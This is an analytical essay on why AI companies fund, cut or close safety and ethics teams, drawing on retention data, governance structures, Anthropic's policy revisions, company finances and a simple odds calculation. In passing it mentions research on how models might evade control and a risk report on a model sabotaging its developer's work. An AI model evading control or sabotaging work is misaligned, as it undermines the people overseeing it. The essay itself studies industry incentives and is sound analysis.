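Suppose two companies are deciding whether to announce a safety team, and only one is serious about safety. If they can close their teams after a year, both will announce one, and outsiders can't tell which company is serious. If they have to fund the teams for four years, only the serious company will announce one. The economist Michael Spence made a similar argument about education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A degree can show employers that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people would find it too hard or expensive to finish.

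A company could make its promise more believable by giving the money away in advance, or by naming amounts and dates that outsiders can check. In early 2023 Sam Altman was talking about endowing a prize, according to the New Yorker article that thezvi quotes. OpenAI could not easily have taken back the prize money after handing it over. But Altman switched to supporting an in-house team. The compute pledge that came with it was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, but it was vague and much easier to break.

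After the announcement, the company compares the cost of keeping the team with the damage from closing it. The second company in the example would save $18 million a year by closing its team, so fear of criticism keeps the team open only if the criticism would cost more than that.

There is little sign that criticism over their safety and ethics teams did Google, Microsoft or OpenAI much harm. They answered much of it with more announcements. Google promised to double its AI ethics staff, Microsoft published staff numbers, and OpenAI set up a safety committee. OpenAI's revenue tripled in the year it closed Superalignment. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). It was still preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher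 resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). The companies might have done even better without the criticism, but any penalty from customers or investors was too small to see.

### Can research funded for image be any good?

Some critics think companies fund research to buy influence as well as goodwill. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared big technology companies with the tobacco industry, which funded academic research while disputing the evidence that smoking was deadly. They argued that grants to universities make technology companies look socially responsible and give them influence over the universities' events and decisions. The grants can also help a company find academics receptive to its views and steer what individual scientists study, which can benefit the company even if nobody falsifies results.

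Abdalla and Abdalla were writing about universities, and a company has even more control over its own employees than over university researchers. But research that a company funds out of self-interest can still be sound. Exxon funded climate research partly to prepare for regulation, and most of its scientists' projections proved accurate. OpenAI published Superalignment's main experiment even though the method did worst on the task closest to ChatGPT. A company that wants to impress experts also has a reason to fund good work, because experts notice bad work.

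A company's choice of what to study deserves more suspicion than its published results, because other researchers can repeat a published experiment but can't check a study the company decided not to do.

### What researchers will give up

Economists have tried to measure how much pay scientists will give up for the freedom to publish. The best scientists can often demand both high pay and freedom, so comparing salaries across scientists would be misleading. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) instead compares multiple job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologist. For example, a biologist might choose between $80,000 at a firm that lets her publish and $95,000 at one that doesn't. Her ability is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the $15,000 difference.

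Stern found that job offers with more scientific freedom tended to pay less, even when he left out offers from universities. The result depended on comparing offers made to the same person. It suggests that a firm can save on salaries by letting its scientists take part in science.

Scientists differ widely in how much money they would want in exchange for not publishing. *The Price of Silence*, based on a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, reports that some would give up publishing for nothing. Those who wanted to publish to advance knowledge asked for more than those who mainly saw papers as a way to get a better job. More able and better trained scientists also asked for more, so a company may have to pay the most to stop the people it most wants to hire from publishing.

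Neither study covered AI researchers or asked about safety. But at OpenAI, a good cause seems to have partly replaced pay. In its early days, programmers accepted much lower salaries to join the company, which Altman was assuring recruits would always be a nonprofit. Such savings could pay for a safety team. If 100 researchers each accepted $200,000 a year less because they trusted their employer, the company would save $20 million a year, the cost of the safety team in the earlier example.

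### "A pretty effective retention tool"

Jan Leike's description of Superalignment as "a pretty effective retention tool" is the most direct evidence that hiring and retention mattered at OpenAI. He co-led the team, so he was well placed to know why people stayed. But he was describing an effect, and that doesn't prove Altman created the team for that purpose. OpenAI could have wanted the research itself and also benefited from keeping the researchers. Leike was also looking back after a public falling-out with the company.

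It isn't clear whether he meant the team itself or the compute pledge. A pledge can persuade researchers to stay before the company has delivered anything, but they will eventually notice if the compute doesn't arrive. Most of the researchers who wrote the team's main paper left within about 13 months of the announcement, though not necessarily because of the broken promise. So a company that funds a team to keep its staff has to spend money sooner than one that only wants to impress the public.

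OpenAI had given way to its staff before. In its early years, executives considered a plan to make governments feel they had to fund the company or fall behind one another. They dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, an adviser who opposed the plan, told The New Yorker that the risk of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman says he was not serious about the plan.

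### Do researchers leave when a company cuts safety?

If closing a safety team makes it harder to keep researchers, staff should move from companies that close teams to companies that don't. Some well-known people did, including Leike, who went to Anthropic. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, has broader data on how many employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki, which counted research and advanced engineering staff.

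| Company | Still employed after two years | Hires for each person who left |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. The ratio was even higher for Google DeepMind, at nearly 11 to 1, although it had none of the six closed or reorganised teams, so OpenAI's losses may not be a penalty for how it treated its safety teams. SignalFire's researchers thought some of the movement was to be expected because Anthropic was "the hot new startup", according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

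Anthropic's high number of hires for each departure partly reflects its growth, since a company that doubles in size must hire many people even if nobody leaves. According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown since 2022 by an average of 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. At those rates, for every 100 staff at the start of a year, Anthropic would hire about 159 people and lose 7, while OpenAI would hire about 118 and lose 21. Even after this rough correction for growth, Anthropic would lose a much smaller proportion of its staff, though company shares or its success could explain this as much as its attitude to safety.

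Google DeepMind is the best available test of whether Stern's finding applies to AI. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the lab had tightened its review of papers and was delaying some strategically sensitive ones by six months. The lab was hiring about 12 people for each one who left in mid-2023, but only about 2 in the summer of 2026. Zeki's researchers thought the publication rules might have contributed to the drop.

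However, current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including low morale, large cash offers, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Some researchers also disliked the lab's shift from open-ended science to improving its Gemini models. Over the previous year, 25% of those who left went to Anthropic, but 21% went to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. So most of them probably didn't choose their new employer because of safety.

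These figures do not separate safety researchers from other staff, so a large loss of safety staff might not show up in them. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI lost nearly half its AGI safety staff in 2024 is more relevant but less reliable. If it is right, OpenAI lost expertise, but the loss did not stop the company from growing.

### Staff who are worried and stay

Employees can also put pressure on a company without leaving. On 28 July 2026, staff at several leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

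The statement shows that many people in the industry worry about safety, but it put little pressure on their employers because it was addressed to the government. OpenAI even welcomed the idea and said it hoped to contribute, in a response quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But asking the government made sense if the signatories thought the problem was the race between companies. A researcher who moves to a more careful lab helps that lab compete but does not slow the race.

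Jacob Coxon came to a similar conclusion after doing research on training AI models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully understood how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted themselves more than their rivals.

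Two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with parts of Coxon's warning and stayed in their jobs. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. So even extreme concern does not reliably make people leave. Coxon's resignation is also weak evidence of how much closing a safety team harms a company, because he left a safety-minded company that still had its safety teams.

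Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team to join METR shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety. He also wrote that many safety researchers he knew felt trapped. They thought less conscientious people would take over if their companies stopped, but they might help cause enormous harm themselves if they continued.

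David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, had quit by early October. In an essay in the Atlantic, he said that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices. Replacing Robinson may be expensive, but he was complaining about the company's culture, and OpenAI can't fix that by keeping a particular team.

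Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind today's AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) on 8 October, a week after news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. He acknowledged that people inside the companies had far more information and resources than outsiders, but argued that their work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, because safety sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to release.

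Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded to build AI that is safe by design. He said that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He therefore had an interest in persuading researchers to leave, but those who did could continue similar research at LawZero.

The effect of Bengio's appeal is still unknown. If many people took his advice, the companies might spend more on safety to keep the rest, or they might find it easier to spend less. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman warned that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its strongest critics. An AI company whose most worried researchers had left would have less need of a safety team to keep its staff happy.

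### Money and automation

As AI companies get richer, they can attract researchers with pay rather than a mission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that new recruits are coming for the pay, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). If he is right, the company's success is attracting people who would mind less if it cut safety research. *The Price of Silence* similarly found that life scientists who cared more about money asked for less of it in return for giving up publishing.

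But high pay doesn't guarantee that researchers will stay. Meta spent heavily to recruit leading AI researchers, and several soon left. Top researchers told Axios that they also cared about compute, influence over what their company builds and freedom to choose their own approach. Employees who have become rich from their shares can also afford to resign on principle. Wealth could therefore make some researchers more willing to leave over safety, while the prospect of wealth attracts others who care less about safety.

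Automation is a greater threat to researchers' bargaining power, and some already fear that they will lose it as AI takes over more of their work. Anthropic's AI agents have beaten human researchers, at little cost, on a problem that Superalignment had worked on. A company that can get research this cheaply has less reason to fund a team just to keep its members from leaving. It would still need people to choose the problems and judge the results, especially where the agents' mistakes are hard to spot. Those people might have more bargaining power than safety researchers do now, but there would probably be fewer of them.

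## Does a leader's conviction protect safety research?

If researchers lose their bargaining power, their work will depend more on what the company's leaders believe. A founder who fears AI may keep funding safety research that the company has no other reason to fund, but only while the founder stays in control and still believes AI is dangerous.

Superalignment lost its strongest defender when Ilya Sutskever lost influence. A leader can also stay in charge but change his views. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe people out simply because it didn't care about them. In June 2025 he wrote, "We'll all get better stuff," according to New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes. He still said alignment was unsolved, but compared it to the problem of algorithms that keep people scrolling on Instagram. Altman may have changed his mind as he learned more, or he may have exaggerated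 his early fears to recruit idealists.

Founders can try to make their beliefs outlast them by writing those beliefs into the company's charter, its rules for choosing directors or the voting rights of its shares. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this.

### OpenAI's founding promises

OpenAI's founders promised not to put speed before safety, and its articles of incorporation made benefiting humanity a legal duty. Its 2018 charter added that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that rival and help it.

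In 2019 OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with that promise at the top, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this. The charter's wording hadn't changed, but OpenAI now needed Microsoft's consent to merge with a safer rival.

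OpenAI's nonprofit originally owned its commercial arm, which capped investors' profits. OpenAI replaced this arrangement in October 2025, and the nonprofit now holds 26% of the company and can still appoint the company's directors. However, all but one of the nonprofit's board members also sit on the company's board, so the nonprofit has few independent people to restrain the company.

Farrow and Marantz also reported in The New Yorker that OpenAI had dropped safety from the main activities listed in its tax filings. OpenAI still had about 200 safety staff in 2026, by Zico Kolter's count, so the filings are better evidence of how it now describes its purpose to the government than of how much it spends on safety.

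OpenAI argues that it needed commercial money to pursue its mission. Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, reported that the founders, including Elon Musk, had decided years earlier that they needed a for-profit company to attract money and talent. Musk donated $38 million, and OpenAI's compute pledge to Superalignment was potentially worth over 26 times as much, so a charity funded by such gifts could not have paid for that research either.

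This is a good argument for raising commercial money, but a weaker one for having nearly the same people on both boards, because OpenAI did not need that overlap to attract investors.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic. Its alignment team studies how to make models behave well and how they might evade control. Chris Olah, one of the company's seven co-founders, started its interpretability team, so that team has had a sponsor among the company's leaders from the start. Both teams have lasted through the commercial race that followed ChatGPT.

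Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty makes it harder for investors to sue directors for spending money on safety, but it doesn't set how much they must spend. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce it. OpenAI's for-profit company is also a public benefit corporation.

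Anthropic's more unusual protection is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that the trust gained the right to elect directors in stages.

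Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November 2026, which changed who elects the rest of the board. The table takes the earlier rules from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) and the rules in the final prospectus from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

| Directors | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now |
|---|---|---|
| Four | The trust | The trust, but employees may get a vote on one |
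| Two | Holders of common stock | All voting shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders |
| One | Investors with preferred stock | The same shareholders, with the same majority for the founders |

The listing gave the founders firm control of three seats, including one that investors used to fill. Public shareholders can't remove a director for spending too much on safety. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company, but their shares carry no general vote.

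The trust could lose its majority on the board. The board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one particular seat and let employees decide, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which relayed a TechCrunch report. If the employees sided with the founders, that director and the founders' three would form a majority. Mowshowitz (2026) also concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees could instead side with the trust, and their support matters, as OpenAI's board learned when it fired Altman.

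A trust also has to use its powers. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, so for at least five months the trust's directors couldn't outvote the rest. Under the rules before the listing, Amodei could break most ties.

The trustees are also not required to put safety research first. The four serving in October were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former head of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thought they looked better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in translation by the Swiss magazine Bilanz, called the trust opaque, and its governing agreement was not public in early October.

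The founders' control is not permanent either. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that their special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the group that holds it. The trust's share has no such limit. So if the founders leave, the trust will matter more, and the beliefs of trustees who have not yet been chosen could decide what happens to the safety teams.

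Voting rights don't reduce what a company owes. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year. The listing raised enough cash to cover the first year, but Anthropic must keep growing quickly to afford the rest. Even leaders who care deeply about safety will feel pressure to use their chips for products.

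### How Anthropic rewrote its safety policy

Anthropic also turned its leaders' beliefs into a rule for launching models. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, a model that reached a certain level of danger needed matching safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause development and release. This gave the people building safeguards a strong claim to staff and money. Anthropic (2026) says the rule pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

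The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Williams and Freund's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, show that the policy has changed many times.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring its current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders |
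| February 2026 | Dropped the implied promise to pause; added public safety goals and regular reports on overall risk |
| April 2026 | Let the trust request outside reviews of those reports and approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | Clarified that AI has not crossed the danger level for automating AI research if overall progress is steady, even if progress would be far slower without AI |

Anthropic said it made the February rewrite because it could not always tell whether a model had crossed a danger level, governments had been slow to act, and one company could not meet the strictest security standards alone. It also argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises to delay only when a model could largely automate AI research and Anthropic either has a clear lead or has strong evidence that every competitor with such a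 model has contained the risk of catastrophe. It says it may also pause in other cases.

Anthropic changed its policy at a convenient time. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed one of the old policy's danger levels, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that level with a much higher one and dropped the requirement. However, Anthropic had already published a report on how its newest model might sabotage its work, and it promised broader risk reports every three to six months.

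Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would break. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous. But they noted that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would have protected its safety teams more directly. The July version makes one official responsible for "the allocation of sufficient resources" but doesn't define "sufficient".

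Anthropic made this change without forcing out the people who believed AI was dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had earlier objected as an OpenAI board member that OpenAI's first conversion undervalued its nonprofit. Karnofsky (2026) acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, though it had always been free to revise the policy. He and Anthropic's leaders think a careful company that falls behind loses its ability to make AI safer. Someone who believes this could take compute away from safety research to keep up with a rival and sincerely think this would make AI safer. So a leader who still believes AI is dangerous may nevertheless reduce support for safety research.

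### Was the November delay a sign of conviction?

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work.

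Delaying the new model by six weeks could cost Anthropic nearly $800 million. That estimate assumes the model would have raised sales by 10%, and that the company takes in about $7.8 billion in six weeks, as it did in the third quarter. But customers might buy later, and investors did not seem worried. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. It also notes that AI safety advocates had been increasingly critical of the company, so the delay could have served Anthropic's reputation as well as its leaders' beliefs.

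Amodei argues that these motives go together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He adds that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, safety spending helps Anthropic hire and sell. Better alignment also makes Claude a better product, so a chief executive who didn't care about safety at all might approve much of the same budget.

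Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That would be stronger evidence of conviction, but he doesn't say in the essay how much it lost, and he has an obvious interest in making the claim.

### A safety team inside a rich company

Google DeepMind's safety researchers have had neither a trust nor controlling founders to protect them. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was the risk that worried him most this century. Google bought the lab in 2014, and DeepMind's safety researchers later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported.

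Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team still grew. Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan wrote in August 2024 that it had expanded by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far that year. The team had therefore nearly doubled in about 20 months, while Google was racing to catch up with ChatGPT. The three also said Legg was the team's executive sponsor.

Part of the team studied alignment, including interpretability and scalable oversight. The rest worked on Google DeepMind's rules for dangerous models and tested its models against them. In 2024 the lab released Gemma Scope, a set of free tools for studying how Google's open models work internally. In 2025 it published a 145-page plan for making AGI safe.

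Wealth doesn't explain why the AGI safety team grew while Ethical AI lost its leaders. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, but Google was also very profitable when it pushed out Ethical AI's leaders. Legg's support may be one reason for the difference. Another possible reason is that the AGI safety team mostly studied future dangers and tested models before release, whereas Ethical AI had publicly criticised a technology that Google was already using in its search engine. The tests were also useful to a company releasing new models, so this team's growth doesn't isolate the effect of a leader's conviction either.

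### Evidence that could separate the motives

Safety spending that clearly loses a company money, and that outsiders don't know about, would be good evidence of conviction, because a secret project brings in no customers, recruits or goodwill unless it also improves the company's products. Evidence about internal spending usually emerges late, through court documents or former staff, as it did with the shortage of compute at Superalignment. Anthropic has begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. If these evaluators could report what share of compute goes to safety research each quarter, outsiders could see whether it falls when a rival releases a better model.

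A shortage of money would also test a leader's conviction, but Anthropic hasn't been short of money recently. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion. Its revenue grew by 45% in a quarter he considered disappointing. A company this rich can fund safety research without giving up much else, though it still has to decide which teams get its chips.

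A sponsor's departure would also provide evidence. If Olah or Legg left and their companies kept funding the same research at the same level, something besides personal conviction must have been protecting it. If the funding fell, the cause would be harder to identify, because a sponsor may leave after learning that cuts are coming. The clearest case would be a sponsor leaving for an unrelated reason, such as illness, while the company's finances and competitors stayed the same.

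## How much can a few closures prove about motives?

If companies pay for safety research out of spare profits, they should cut it when money is short. A simple way to check this is to look at their published accounts.

### Were the companies short of money?

Google's parent company, Alphabet (2022), reported a profit of $40.3 billion for 2020, when Timnit Gebru left Ethical AI, and $76 billion for 2021, when Google fired Margaret Mitchell. Microsoft (2023) reported $72.4 billion for the financial year in which it closed its ethics and society team.

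OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 (Ma, 2024, *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales*), and by mid-2026 it was losing twice that every quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Investors covered the losses. They put in $6.6 billion in October 2024, at a valuation of more than $150 billion, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI's largest funding round raised $122 billion, according to Latka, a website that compiles company data.

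| Team | Period | Profit or loss | Money paid to investors or raised from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI | 2020 and 2021 | Profits of $40.3 billion and $76 billion | Bought back $31.1 billion and $50.3 billion of its own shares |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | Year to June 2023 | Profit of $72.4 billion | Paid shareholders $9.7 billion in the last three months alone |
| OpenAI, Superalignment and AGI Readiness | 2024 | Expected loss of about $5 billion | Raised $6.6 billion |
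| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | April to June 2026, soon after the closure | Operating loss of $10.1 billion | Relied on investors, with rounds of up to $122 billion |
| OpenAI, Preparedness (disputed) | July to September 2026 | Operating loss of $10.9 billion | Relied on investors, and was preparing to sell shares to the public |

Google and Microsoft could easily afford their teams. If each member of Google's Ethical AI team cost $1 million a year, the whole team of about a dozen would have cost about $12 million, which Alphabet made in profit in under three hours in 2020. At the same cost per person, Microsoft's 30-person team would have cost less than four hours' profit. Microsoft's profit was slightly lower than the year before, but it rose by 6% if one-off items in both years are excluded.

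A more careful version of the theory is that a company no longer has spare profits once a strong rival appears. Microsoft's executives may have felt in 2022 that they needed all their resources for the AI race. But keeping 30 people would not have noticeably reduced what the company could invest in OpenAI.

OpenAI poses a different problem for the theory. Latka notes that the company has never claimed to be profitable, so it apparently set up all four teams without spare profits. If investors' money counted as spare, a company that could still raise money would always have some, and no closure could count against the theory.

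Spare profits may still help a company afford safety research, but they don't explain which teams it keeps. Google kept funding responsible AI after the dispute and promised to expand it, which a poorer company might not have done.

### Time, compute and patience

Microsoft was shorter of time than of money, as John Montgomery's recorded remarks about the rush to release OpenAI's models show. Google also had the money, but its managers seem to have lost patience with a team that criticised a valuable technology and then publicly fought over it.

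Compute cost OpenAI far more than staff did. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position* (2024) reports that the company expected to spend $3 billion on training models and $2 billion on running them that year, but only $700 million on salaries. OpenAI's computing capacity tripled between 2023 and 2024, so even on the generous reading of the Superalignment pledge, the promised compute would have shrunk to about 7% of the total. That share of the $5 billion compute budget is about $350 million, or half the company's salary bill. Executives who refused the team's requests for compute were protecting an expensive resource, even though the team's 25 or so salaries were trivial.

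More money doesn't immediately solve a shortage of compute, because a company has to order chips and find data centres to run them. OpenAI could therefore have plenty of cash and still have too few chips.

Compute needs cannot explain why OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which mostly did policy research. A sudden shortage of cash cannot explain it either, because OpenAI closed the team the same month it completed what TheWrap calls the largest venture capital round in history. The team had just lost its leader, and OpenAI chose not to replace him.

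### Two more companies: Twitter and Meta

Twitter set up a machine learning ethics team in 2021 to check its algorithms for bias and other harms. The company stopped using an automatic photo-cropping tool after the team found evidence that it treated people differently by race, according to Gizmodo (2022). Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed the team about a week later. One member wrote that all but one person on the team had gone.

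Musk said he had "no choice when the company is losing over $4M/day", or about $1.5 billion a year, The Quint reported. Twitter lost $221 million in 2021, largely because it settled a shareholder lawsuit, according to Local 10 (2022). If Musk's figure was right, Twitter had a much stronger financial reason for cuts than Google or Microsoft did.

The team's former head, Rumman Chowdhury, suspected another reason. In an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), she said people mistook ethics work for part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) cites a Wired report that the team knew Musk intended to eliminate it and rushed to publish months of research before he took over. But Musk had reportedly considered dismissing up to 75% of Twitter's staff, so he may have planned to cut the team whatever he thought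 of its work.

In September 2022, Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, a group of about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers. According to the headline of Taylor's *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (2022), a vice president had praised the team a year earlier. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023.

Meta disbanded the second team even though its profit rose 69%, from $23.2 billion in 2022 to $39.1 billion in 2023 (Meta, 2024). The company had plenty of money to pay the staff it was cutting. In 2023 it spent $20 billion buying back its own shares, while its workforce shrank by 22%.

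Most of Meta's Responsible AI staff moved to its generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure, according to The Financial Express' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023). Meta said it wanted them closer to its core products, and Microsoft had said much the same about its own ethics staff. Eight months earlier, Meta had told Fortune that responsible AI was still "a priority". The work may have remained a priority, but Meta's statement did not help anyone predict what would happen to the team.

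### Why these cases can mislead

Closures usually get more news coverage than teams that continue. Bove's article relays a *Financial Times* roundup of cuts at Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Twitter, many of which other publications had reported first. Google called the claims about the company inaccurate. Even if every item is right, the roundup cannot show how common closures were, because it does not list the teams that companies kept. For example, the AGI safety team at Google DeepMind and the alignment team at Anthropic both continued through the competition that followed ChatGPT's release.

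A systematic count would start with every safety or ethics team that existed on a certain date and follow each one, whether or not it closed. Lauren Edelman did something similar in her study of equal opportunity offices. The count would also need to compare these teams with ordinary teams of similar size, because technology companies reorganise often.

When a company is closing teams of all kinds in general layoffs, the loss of an ethics team is weaker evidence that it objected to ethics work. Meta's layoffs of November 2022, for example, removed an entire 50-person machine learning research team called Probability, according to VentureBeat. Its members worked on subjects other than ethics, such as chip design and recommendations.

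Twitter dismissed about half its staff but nearly all of its ethics team. How strongly this suggests deliberate targeting depends on whether Musk was cutting individual employees or whole teams. If the team had ten members and he had tossed a coin for each employee, the chance that at least nine would lose their jobs is about 1%. If he had tossed one coin for each team, the chance of losing the whole team would have been 50%. Twitter also closed its entire human rights team, so Musk was evidently cutting some teams as a whole. But both teams studied harm, so he may have been targeting that kind of work.

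Even a clear decision to close one team can have several explanations. Analysts quoted in TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* suggested that the team had not contributed enough to revenue, that its members would be more useful working alongside engineers, or that Meta was streamlining the company. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University added that Meta might be preparing for new laws, which would make compliance more urgent than advice on ethics. These explanations could all be true, and all came from people outside Meta.

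Personal conflict can also change the outcome. If Gebru had got on better with her managers, Google might have kept her and still removed its name from her paper. OpenAI might have treated Superalignment differently if Ilya Sutskever had not voted to fire Sam Altman. Neither conflict is strong evidence of why other companies pay for safety research.

The people who explain closures usually have something to gain or lose. Former staff may want to justify leaving, while companies don't want to admit that they put speed first. Google, Meta and Microsoft all told Fortune in 2023 that ethics was central to their AI research, but they probably would have said so whether or not it was true. Statements that hurt the speaker's own side are more convincing. Rosie Campbell, for example, compared OpenAI favourably with xAI when she was Musk's witness.

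### What are six closures worth?

A simple calculation shows how much these problems matter. Suppose there are only two possible explanations of why companies fund safety research. Either they want better products, or their leaders sincerely believe AI is dangerous. Suppose also that someone starts out thinking the two are equally likely, and that a closure is twice as likely if the product explanation is true. Each new closure changes the odds as follows:

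new odds = old odds × (chance of the closure under the product explanation ÷ chance under the conviction explanation)

Each independent closure doubles the odds in favour of the product explanation, so six would give 64 to 1. But OpenAI's four closures are not independent, because they happened under the same chief executive and Mission Alignment had inherited projects from AGI Readiness. If they count as one event, only three events remain and the odds fall to 8 to 1.

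Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. Suppose a team has a 20% chance of closing in a given year under the product explanation and a 10% chance under the conviction explanation. If a researcher picks one company in advance and its team closes, the closure is twice as likely under the product explanation. But a reporter might watch 15 companies and write a story if any of them closes its team. The chance of a story is then 96% under the product explanation and 79% under the conviction explanation, a ratio of only about 1.2.

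| Assumptions | Calculation | Odds for the product explanation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six independent closures | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| OpenAI's four count as one | 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Selective reporting as well | 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 | About 1.7 to 1 | 63% |

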